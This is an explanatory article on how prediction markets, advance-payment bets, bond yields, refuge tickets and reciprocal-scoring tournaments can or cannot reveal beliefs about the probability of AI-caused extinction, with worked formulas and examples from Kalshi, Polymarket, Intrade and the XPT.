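The two big real-money platforms are Kalshi, a US exchange, and Polymarket, which sends US customers to a separate site. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on the two platforms that track risks such as bank failures, with $3.8 billion in trades. Geopolitics is the largest category, and 199 of the markets follow armed conflicts daily or weekly.

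Neither platform appears to list a contract on AI extinction. US law may be part of the reason. A 2010 amendment to the Commodity Exchange Act lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, prohibit contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and illegal activity, among other things, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The amendment doesn't list mass death, and an accident with an AI system is neither war nor terrorism, but the commission can add similar activities by rule. An exchange would also struggle to sell the contract, because traders who bet on extinction could never collect if they were right.

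The existing AI contracts concern companies. On October 10, 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the price was too high to ignore because the traders had real money at risk. Traders on both sides could expect to be alive in November to collect their winnings, and three weeks' interest is negligible, so this price largely avoids the problems with extinction questions. But it is only weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic might pause because of a frightening discovery, a court order or a technical fault, and a pause might itself make a catastrophe less likely.

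### The cost of waiting

Suppose the true chance of some event is 1% and "yes" costs 10 cents. A trader who knows this can buy "no" for 90 cents and expect 99 cents back, a gain of 10%. If a savings account pays 4% a year, the same 90 cents grows to 99 cents in about 2.4 years:

0.90 × 1.04ᵗ = 0.99, so t = ln(1.1) / ln(1.04) ≈ 2.4

If the question takes longer than that to resolve, the trader is better off leaving the mistake alone. Larger mistakes can persist on questions with longer waits.

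| Time to resolution | Highest "yes" price not worth correcting, if the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8% |
| 2.4 years | 10% |
| 5 years | 19% |
| 10 years | 33% |
| 73 years (2100) | 94% |

Tying up capital costs traders much less when a price is too low. If the true chance is 10% and "yes" costs 1 cent, a buyer expects a tenfold return, which a 4% savings account would take almost 59 years to match. On ordinary questions, tied-up capital therefore lets small probabilities stay too high for much longer than too low.

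A platform can reduce the cost by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi started at 4.05% a year, and by December 2026 it was paying 3.5% to US customers with an average balance of at least $250. If "no" stays at 90 cents and the trader moves each interest payment into the 4% account, correcting the price is worthwhile when the question resolves within about 15 years, compared with 2.4 years without interest. That would matter for a question about 2035, but very little for one about 2100.

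In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% interest, which it said was meant to keep long-term prices accurate, but only on 13 listed questions. These were all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, and none were about AI. Interest on either platform would do little for buyers of "yes" on extinction, because they would still never receive the dollar.

### Long-term prices on Intrade

Page and Clemen modelled how having to lock up money until a question resolves should affect prices, and checked their predictions against trades on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed. In their model, traders demand a certain return for locking up their money. If they demand 10% and "yes" costs 10 cents, only those who put the chance above 11% will buy "yes", and only those who put it below 1% will buy "no". Everyone in between stays out. Most of them think the price is too high, so their absence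 pushes it up. At 90 cents the effect is reversed, so prices at both ends drift towards 50%.

Page and Clemen's data covered 1,787 markets and more than 512,000 trades. The markets began between 2002 and 2007, and over half were about sport. Page and Clemen grouped linked markets, such as those on different candidates for one office, and drew ten trades at random from each group so that the biggest elections wouldn't dominate the sample. They then compared prices with how often the events happened.

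| Price | Events that happened, all markets | Events that happened, political markets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

The bias was worse for prices more than 100 days before a contract expired, as the model predicts. It also seemed to be a mistake that traders might sensibly leave uncorrected. Page and Clemen simulated buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below. In the later half of their data, this strategy returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing from it.

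Intrade paid interest on balances over $20,000, but its prices still showed the bias. One explanation Page and Clemen offer is that skilled traders have better uses for their money. If they can make 2% on each of five quick trades in a year, they earn over 10%, so interest at a bank's rate wouldn't persuade them to wait. Far more traders qualify for interest on Kalshi, where the minimum balance is $250, so its prices would be a better test of whether interest reduces the bias.

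The average Intrade market in the study lasted 205 days and the longest 649, so the bias over decades is only a theoretical prediction. The theory also doesn't fit the smallest probabilities. If savings accounts pay 5%, the model implies that nobody should trade below 5 cents with a year or more to go. But people did trade at those prices, and prices close to zero matched the outcomes well. The study therefore gives more reason to distrust a long-term price of 20% than one of 1%.

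*Empirical Calibration of Polymarket*, a newer comparison of prices with outcomes in 7,661 resolved markets, also finds that calibration improves as resolution approaches. It reports good calibration at the extremes, but a reader objected that the comparison assumes prices are spread evenly within each band, which could mislead most near 0% and 100%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes earlier calibration research as broadly positive but mixed. One study it cites found election markets reasonably calibrated overall but biased at extreme probabilities, so the good fit near zero on Intrade may not hold in every market.

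### Two forces that don't cancel

On an extinction question, the two problems push the price in opposite directions. People who think "yes" is underpriced have no reason to buy it, because they can't collect if they're right, so the price can fall towards zero. People who think "yes" is overpriced have little reason to bet against it, because their money would be tied up for decades, so the price can stay high. Even if the two effects were equally strong, they wouldn't necessarily produce an accurate price, because both keep traders out of the market, leaving fewer people to correct a wrong price.

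The table shows when a trader who puts the probability at 10% would buy, assuming they hold the contract until it resolves and could earn 4% elsewhere.

| Question resolves in | Survival weight (λ) | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 8.9% | 20% |
| 3 years | 0 | never | 20% |
| 73 years | 1 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 73 years | 0 | never | 95% |

In the last row, extinction by 2100, this trader would not trade at any price up to 95%. The 14% on Dillard's market is therefore compatible with almost any beliefs among people who trade for profit, and the price must come mainly from people who trade for other reasons. Page and Clemen suspected that such people were behind the extreme prices on Intrade, and guessed that some liked gambling and others wanted to send a message through the price. A market on human extinction probably attracts many people who want to send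 a message.

Traders can sell a contract before it resolves. Someone who buys "yes" at 14 cents and sells at 20 after frightening news has made a profit they can spend. Resale therefore gives pessimists a usable reward even when λ is zero, and it lets sceptics get their money back before 2100. But both are then betting on what other traders will pay later, so the price may follow the public mood closely without being any nearer to the true risk.

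Both forces depend on traders caring about what they win, and traders care less about play money. A user can spend Ṁ50 on "yes" to say that AI is dangerous, without losing anything they could have used outside the site. That weakens the pull towards zero. In a disaster that left most people alive, mana would probably lose more of its value than dollars would, since its value depends on one website and on people still wanting to play.

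Traders who take the game seriously give up at least as much by tying up mana for years as they would by tying up dollars. A new user who put the whole Ṁ1,000 on "no" at Dillard's price would have about Ṁ1,160 in 2100. For a good trader who could earn 20% a year on short questions, correcting the earlier example, a price of 10% when the true probability is 1%, would be worthwhile only if the question resolved within about six months. Skilled traders in dollars face the same choice, but a badly wrong dollar price can also attract outsiders with large sums and cheap credit. No investment fund will buy mana to correct a price on Manifold, because it could never withdraw the profit.

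## Bets and loans that pay the pessimist in advance

A "yes" bet on human extinction can pay out only after everyone has died, when the winner cannot collect. In an advance-payment bet, the sceptic instead pays the pessimist immediately. The pessimist can spend the money before an agreed date, and repays a larger sum on that date if the world still exists.

A few people have made bets about AI that pay the pessimist in advance. The same reasoning applies to any loan, so some economists look at interest rates on government bonds for signs that investors expect a catastrophe.

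### The break-even belief

Suppose the sceptic pays X now and the pessimist repays Y after T years if the world survives. If both can earn a real interest rate of r elsewhere (interest after inflation), a certain payment of Y in T years is worth Y / (1 + r)ᵀ today. But the repayment isn't certain, because there is some probability q that the world ends first. The two sides of the bet are worth the same when:

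X = (1 − q) × Y / (1 + r)ᵀ

q = 1 − X(1 + r)ᵀ / Y

Here q is the probability a person would have to assign to doom to be indifferent between the two sides of the bet. In earlier formulas it was a forecaster's report. A person expects to gain by taking the upfront money if they think doom is more likely than q, and by paying it if they think doom is less likely. The survival weight drops out of the formula because no money changes hands after the catastrophe.

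In January 2017, Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether "nonaligned" AI (AI whose goals don't match human values) would end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for US consumer prices, if it doesn't. With no real interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the probability of this catastrophe is 1 − 100/200 = 50%. At a real interest rate of 1%, $100 would grow to about $114 over the 13 years, which lowers the break-even probability to 43%. At 5.5%, the $100 would double without any bet, so the break-even probability is practically zero. Caplan therefore described the wager as primarily a bet that real rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

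The bet defines the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are alive on the Earth's surface in 2030, so Yudkowsky or his heirs would owe him money even after a disaster that killed 99% of people. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

### What accepting the bet reveals

If both men were betting only to make money and could earn 1% elsewhere, Yudkowsky's probability must have been above 43% and Caplan's below it. Two people whose probabilities were 44% and 42% would have accepted the same terms, as would two whose probabilities were 99% and zero.

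A questioner could learn more by offering the pessimist a range of repayments and noting the largest one they would accept. For $100 paid in 2017 and a real interest rate of 1%, the formula gives these limits:

| Pessimist's belief in doom by 2030 | Largest repayment worth accepting | Sceptic's real return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $120 | 1.4% |
| 10% | $126 | 1.8% |
| 20% | $142 | 2.7% |
| 50% | $228 | 6.5% |
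| 90% | $1,138 | 20.6% |

The last column shows why these bets are a poor way to elicit moderate estimates. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% can offer a sceptic a return of at most 1.8% a year, and the sceptic could get 1% without trusting anybody for 13 years. Few people would lend to a stranger for at most 0.8 percentage points more a year. The pessimists who can find partners are mostly those who think catastrophe is about as likely as not, or who have some other reason to bet.

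Yudkowsky gave another reason for the bet in a comment under Caplan's announcement. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his own, and Yudkowsky wanted to exploit this pattern, half as a joke, by giving Caplan a stake in the world's survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", so it doesn't establish that he put the probability of doom above 43%.

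Another commenter there said he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if the chance of both is 1%. Yudkowsky could accept this bet because he expects such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubts that anyone will build one. Making the bet void unless the AI is built would rule out the second reason.

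### Colbourn's bets and the problem of repayment

Larger sums make it clearer how much these bets depend on trust. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes Vasco Grilo's bet with Colbourn, who had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they will pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

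In his published calculation, Grilo expects the share fund that holds his savings to return 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the period. The bet is therefore worthwhile for him if he can expect to receive at least 60% of the promised €20,000, so his break-even belief in the formula is 40%. He estimated the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year. He expected to receive 90% of the money, mainly because Colbourn might not pay in full, a risk he weighted about 270,000 times as heavily as extinction.

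Colbourn's side is harder to interpret. He thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to repay, which would make the bet roughly neutral at zero interest. But he also expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the deadline if the world survived, and the bet meant he didn't have to sell any of them to make the donation himself. For someone who can double his money in that time, the formula gives a break-even belief of zero or below, so the bet would be attractive even without any risk of doom.

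Neither man found a way to fully guarantee repayment. Colbourn had heard that a contract securing the debt on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. Escrow would require both sides to trust a third party with the money, and an automated contract holding cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt in case the currency's price crashed. Colbourn preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he said was worth more to him than the sums involved, but he didn't expect strangers to take his word for it. Paying in donations helped, as Grilo said Colbourn's altruistic motive made him more confident of repayment.

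Collateral would protect the sceptic against default but make the advance useless to the pessimist. Suppose a pessimist with €20,000 in savings locks up all of it as security to receive €10,000 for a campaign. The pessimist never gets to spend the locked money, because either the world ends or the sceptic takes it as repayment. The pessimist could instead give the campaign €10,000 from savings and keep the other €10,000 to spend in either case. An advance therefore helps only a pessimist who can leave the repayment unsecured, and such a person may spend everything before the debt falls due.

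If the sceptic expects a probability d of default in a surviving world, Y in the formula becomes (1 − d)Y. On the terms of the 2017 bet, with interest at 1%, a 10% chance of default lowers the sceptic's break-even belief from 43% to 37%, and a 40% chance lowers it to 5%. The chance of default also depends on the pessimist's belief in doom, since a person who is sure that the world is about to end has the least reason to keep money for repaying debts.

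In April 2026, Colbourn made a second bet, this time with Caplan. Caplan paid him $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The terms look the same as Yudkowsky's, and at zero interest the break-even belief is still 50%. But a 50% chance of doom works out to about 17% a year over less than four years, compared with about 5% a year over the 13 years of Yudkowsky's bet. Caplan thought this bet was a much better deal for him, but added that pessimists should see his defeat as even more foreseeable than in 2017, given how fast AI had progressed.

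### Borrowing from a bank instead

In a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage also pays the borrower in advance, and the lender can't collect if the world ends. The terms of Colbourn's bet with Grilo imply a real interest rate of about 20% a year. One critic said Colbourn would have done better to borrow €10,000 commercially and repay about €15,000 after four years.

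Colbourn replied that he couldn't. His income was small and irregular, and a bank had turned him down for a mortgage. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise. If pessimists could borrow freely at rate r, none would promise a sceptic more than X(1 + r)ᵀ. Putting that repayment into the formula gives a break-even belief of zero. The easier it is to borrow, the less a bet on the market's terms can show about how likely a pessimist thinks doom is. A pessimist who agrees to worse terms than a bank would offer must want something from the bet besides the loan.

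Colbourn described his main motive as "putting my money where my mouth is" and hoped that publicity from the bet would persuade others to take the danger seriously. Some readers objected that a bet made at a loss to advertise a belief is a worse guide to how strongly the bettor holds it. That is a fair complaint about the odds, but offering to pay back up to $250,000 is still stronger evidence of sincerity than stating a percentage in an interview. Yudkowsky's $100 is much weaker evidence, and one commenter mocked the idea of using trivial sums to prove sincerity about the weightiest matters.

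Caplan argues that pessimists who took their own view seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, yet he has never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing". Whether such borrowing makes sense depends heavily on the probability and date of doom. At a real interest rate of 8%, a borrower repays $136 on a four-year loan of $100. Someone who values money equally now and then should take the loan only if they put the probability of doom within those four years above 26%. Most worried researchers give a lower probability or a later date. Even someone close to certain may have savings to spend first, or may not want a more lavish life while trying to prevent a disaster. Caplan's argument has some force against people who predict almost certain doom within a few years, but very little against a researcher who says 10% by 2100.

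### Interest rates as a bet by the whole economy

One person who borrows more or saves less has no effect on interest rates, but if millions did so, lenders could charge more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that interest rates therefore contain information about AI. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make them very rich, because extra money would be worth less to them later than it is now. Either expectation should raise real interest rates.

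In the simplest version of their model, the real interest rate is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including the yearly risk of extinction. With σ = 1, ρ = 1% and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

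Part of the evidence linking real interest rates to growth comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Professional forecasts from 89 countries and data on surges in valuable patents also support the link. The bond data are weaker than they look because the periods overlap, and because growth and interest rates both used to be higher, so many of the data points may reflect the same long decline. All of this evidence concerns growth, but for the effect of expected death, Chow and colleagues rely on theory and earlier research into mortality and saving.

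Real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023. They gave the example of a 50-year inflation-linked bond that Britain sold in autumn 2021 at −2.4% a year. At that rate, £100 shrinks to about £30 of purchasing power by the end, so anyone expecting to be dead or very rich by then would have little reason to buy the bond. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) drew the first conclusion, citing a 30-year real rate of 1.6% that May.

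However, low interest rates can be evidence against only some beliefs about extinction risk. If everyone expects extinction with probability q within T years, lenders need an extra annual return of (1 − q)^(−1/T) − 1 to compensate. A 50% chance within ten years should add about 7 percentage points to the real rate, which would be easy to see. A 10% chance within ten years should add about 1.1 points. The survey researchers' median of 5%, if it applied to 2100, would add only 0.07 points, and ordinary economic news moves bond yields by more than that. So we can't tell from bond yields whether investors put the risk by 2100 at 5% or zero.

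It also isn't clear whose beliefs interest rates reflect. Chow and colleagues note that far-sighted investors could push rates up even if ordinary consumers foresaw nothing. But an investor who bets on higher rates profits only if rates rise while money still matters, which requires many other people to become worried in time. World wealth is hundreds of trillions of dollars, so a few rich pessimists can't move rates just by spending more. On this view, interest rates reflect the beliefs of savers in general more than those of the best-informed traders.

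Some economists doubt that expecting rapid growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues concede that rapid growth might leave rates unchanged if AI kept creating new goods people were eager to buy, or if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours. They say expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

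Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that in a standard model "doom" and "bliss" (an end to scarcity) have identical effects on asset prices, because money is useless after either. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against both, but high rates could mean that investors expect to die or that they expect never to need money again.

### How bond yields respond to AI news

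Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If investors took doom or explosive growth seriously, impressive new models should have pushed real rates up instead.

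To check that this wasn't chance, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. They also used Metaculus to sort the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI moved closer or further away. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. Random dates would produce a fall that large less than 1% of the time with a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and about 4% of the time with 30. A second test, which keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the yields in time, supports the result for the shorter window (3%) but not the longer one (12%).

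Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simple model implies that the average release lowered the yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, lowered expected growth, or did some of both. If the change in that probability were the whole explanation, it would have fallen by 2.9 points in total over the 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, about 26% over a decade, and then lose most of their fear or hope just as AI was improving faster than forecasters expected. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible.

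Comparing an ordinary government bond with an inflation-linked one that matures on the same day tests whether changing beliefs about doom or bliss could be the only cause. Both bonds would become useless if the world ended before they matured, so a change in the probability of that should move their prices by the same proportion and leave the ratio between them unchanged. Around the releases, the ratio did change for bonds with about nine years or more to run, so something else must have affected prices.

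Investors may fear a disaster that people survive. Someone who expects to be alive but poor wants safe savings, and more demand for safe bonds lowers their yields. A survival weight above 1 raises reported probabilities for the same reason. Fear of an AI catastrophe that killed 10% of people could therefore push yields down, while fear of extinction would push them up. If investors feared both, the two effects might cancel out, leaving yields little changed.

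Falling yields also have less alarming explanations. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. The gains may go to people who own shares, while those who hold safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), also doubt that falling yields show pessimism about growth. They suggest that AI-driven growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi see no strong pattern of that kind.

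The result also depends on which model releases are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields moved in the opposite direction after those releases. The total effect of AI news on yields may therefore be smaller than the original sample suggests.

Company spending points more clearly to high hopes for growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, were expected to spend about twice that in 2026, and that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. This spending is little help in estimating the probability of extinction, because a firm that expects either enormous profits or extinction will invest for the profits, as its money would be useless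 after extinction.

### Refuge tickets

In *Refuge Markets*, Robin Hanson proposes tickets to a shelter stocked with years of food and power. Each ticket would give its holder a place on a particular date, and would be most valuable in a disaster. People could trade the tickets years ahead. If traders thought a disaster had become more likely around some date, the price of tickets for that date should rise. Unlike a contract on extinction, a ticket is worth having until the shelter closes its doors.

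Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates, how rich people are and how much they enjoy staying underground. Hanson's later Overcoming Bias post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection, such as a cheap airport hotel with the refuge dug beneath it. The number of resort tickets that people will trade for one refuge ticket is the signal of danger. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year. Ticket sales wouldn't cover the whole cost, so somebody who wanted the information would have to subsidise the shelter.

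The exchange rate between the tickets doesn't translate directly into a probability. Suppose a week at the resort costs $300, the chance of a disaster that week is 1 in 25,000, a place in the refuge raises the holder's chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, and buyers value their survival at $5 million. The protection is worth $5 million × 0.5 / 25,000 = $100, so a refuge ticket should cost $400. The price would be the same if the disaster were ten times as likely but the refuge helped only a tenth as much.

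This is a serious weakness when the risk is AI. A refuge might protect people from a pandemic designed with the help of AI. But if a hostile superintelligence could find and open every shelter, traders would pay nothing extra for a place in one, however likely they thought such an AI was. A low price could therefore mean either that traders felt safe or that they thought hiding was pointless.

Comparing prices under different conditions avoids part of the problem. Hanson suggests tickets that are valid only if a particular event happens first, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and Russia or the start of a climate engineering programme. A government could do the same with a moratorium on advanced AI. If a refuge ticket cost 1.2 resort tickets with a moratorium and 1.5 without one, traders would evidently expect the moratorium to make the disasters that refuges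 protect against less likely or less deadly. One reader objected that in a crisis the people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replies that the prices are still useful if there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour its tickets, and that the comparison is misleading only if this chance depends on the policy.

Holders can sell tickets before the date arrives, as they can with contracts on extinction. *Bets on an Extreme Future* treats Hanson's tickets as an example of betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and should know more. Today's price then depends on whether later traders will judge the danger well.

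Stuart Armstrong doubts that they will. He argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that markets don't punish people for underestimating a rare disaster until it happens, and this objection applies to refuge tickets too. In the example above, a trader who thinks there is no risk can promise refuge places for $400, set aside the $300 for a resort room, and keep $100 a week. If the true risk is 1 in 25,000 each week, the disaster that would prove the trader wrong will take about 480 years on average. Even then, Armstrong notes, people without tickets suffer for their mistake only if the refuge lets ticket holders in and those outside fare worse.

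## Tournaments and panels that score forecasters on each other's answers

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome, or wouldn't survive it, can score forecasters against other forecasters' answers. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn a reward for predicting what another skilled group will say. The organiser can pay them within days, before any catastrophe, so the survival weight doesn't affect what they report. The quality of the forecasts then depends on what forecasters think the other group is aiming at.

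### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams and prevents the teams from communicating. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast. The organiser then pays more for predictions with a smaller squared distance from that median.

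Teams may try to match each other's guesses. Karger and colleagues illustrate this danger with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can guess zero without effort, find 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, Anna loses the prize by doing the modelling and answering 500 million.

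One conscientious forecaster is enough to change this. Suppose Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the modelling, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number. Then nobody can win by answering zero or 100 million. If the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium is for all three to do the work. Bob and Charlie don't need to know who the conscientious forecaster is, and the argument holds for any number of forecasters.

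Karger and colleagues also model forecasters who care about the truth for its own sake. If α is the weight a forecaster puts on being right and π is the weight of the prize for being close to the others, the best report is:

report = (α × own estimate + π × expected answer of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who has no reason to think the others' estimates are higher or lower than hers will use her own as her best guess of theirs, so she reports it. A larger prize gives her a reason to work harder but doesn't change her report. Suppose instead that she believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% and expects the other team to say 1%. She reports 3% if the two weights are equal, and 1.4% if the prize weighs nine times as much. A larger prize therefore makes dissenters hide more of their disagreement.

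The main protection against this is to choose a target group with such a good record that nobody expects it to be biased. Karger and colleagues also suggest using large teams whose members share what they find, because a forecaster might otherwise ignore a useful article in an obscure language that the other team is unlikely to have seen. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Organisers can also require visible contributions to team discussions to discourage laziness, and keep membership anonymous so that friends on opposite teams can't agree on their answers in advance.

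### Three related methods

Peer prediction scores people by how well their answer predicts someone else's. Suppose an organiser asks two researchers whether a new AI model is dangerous. The organiser knows that one researcher will call the model dangerous 70% of the time if the other finds it dangerous, and 20% of the time if the other finds it safe. The organiser therefore treats an answer of "dangerous" as a 70% forecast that the colleague will say "dangerous", treats "safe" as a 20% forecast, and applies the Brier penalty to each. If the colleague is honest, a researcher who finds the model dangerous expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.46 for lying. But the organiser must know the percentages in advance, and two researchers who always say "dangerous" without examining the model each get a lower penalty of 0.09.

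The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of respondents they expect to give each answer. Let xₖ be the share who actually choose answer k, ȳₖ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yₖ one person's prediction of it. In the simplest version, a person who chooses answer j scores:

ln(xⱼ / ȳⱼ) + Σ xₖ ln(yₖ / xₖ)

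The sum over all the answers rewards accurate predictions. The term before it rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If everyone predicts that 20% of researchers will put the risk of AI extinction above 10%, and 30% do, those researchers gain ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 and the rest lose 0.13. This favours honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence that others share it, so they should expect everyone else to underestimate how common it is. With many respondents who start from the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium. The method can make people state their opinions truthfully, but those opinions may still be wrong.

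A self-resolving prediction market treats its last forecast as the outcome. Traders change the market's probability one at a time, and after each change there is some chance that the market closes. The last few traders receive a flat fee. A trader who earlier moved the probability from s to q earns the following amount if the market closes at r:

r ln(q/s) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − s))

A move from 5% to 8% earns 0.028 if the market closes at 12%, and loses 0.007 if it closes back at 5%. A trader's best report depends only on the average closing forecast they expect. Traders who think later traders will be honest and better informed should expect that average to equal their own belief, so they do best by reporting that belief. The argument fails if later traders simply follow the price, because a trader who can raise the closing forecast to 20% by moving the market there will profit from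 exaggerating.

### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, Covid-19 cases in India and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned the 1,284 people in the final sample to three groups. One group competed for five $100 prizes by getting closest to the outcomes, and another by getting closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided who won the prizes.

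| Group | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Scored on the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Not scored | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

The errors are measured in standard deviations from the control group's average. Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on this measure, and both clearly beat no scoring. On another measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts instead of their middle estimate, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

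The superforecasters whom participants tried to predict in this experiment were competing for an accuracy prize, and their forecasts were scored against outcomes a few weeks later. No panel on human extinction can score its forecasters this way. The experiment is good evidence that people will work to match accurate forecasters, but it didn't test what happens when two groups are scored only against each other's answers.

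An earlier tournament, in August 2020, came closer to testing that. Two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's forecasts of US deaths from Covid-19, with no new policies and under 13 possible policies or combinations of policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies' effects on deaths that year in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

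The forecasters agreed with each other but underestimated the death toll in both years. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 were similar, so forecasters scored on outcomes might have made the same mistake, but nobody would discover such a mistake on a question that never resolves.

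### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a contest in which newspaper readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Reciprocal scoring has the same structure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) describes the hope that the most accurate answer will be a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, each has reason to give the most accurate answer.

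But forecasters may find it easier to converge on other answers, such as a round number or the median from the last tournament. If both teams believe that superforecasters are sceptical about AI risk, they can all win by giving a low number without thinking about AI.

In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and say the method stops working if forecasters can guess the other team's leanings. They therefore treat agreement as a "silver standard", which an organiser should trust only to the extent that it reduces noise or bias, or predicts outcomes that people can later check. They recommend pairing reciprocal questions with ordinary ones that resolve within a few years, to see how quickly the two kinds of accuracy diverge.

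This is a reasonable answer for forecasts a few years ahead. For extinction by 2100, it still requires an argument that people who are good at checkable questions are also good at this one. It has also become harder to meet the condition that nobody can guess the other team's leanings. The Forecasting Research Institute has published superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, so anyone asked to predict their median in a new tournament can start from the published one.

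### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, biological risks, climate change or existential risk in general. It combined scoring on outcomes, reciprocal scoring and prizes for persuasion.

Participants first made their own forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, which the organisers merged into mixed teams in the next stage. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their answers.

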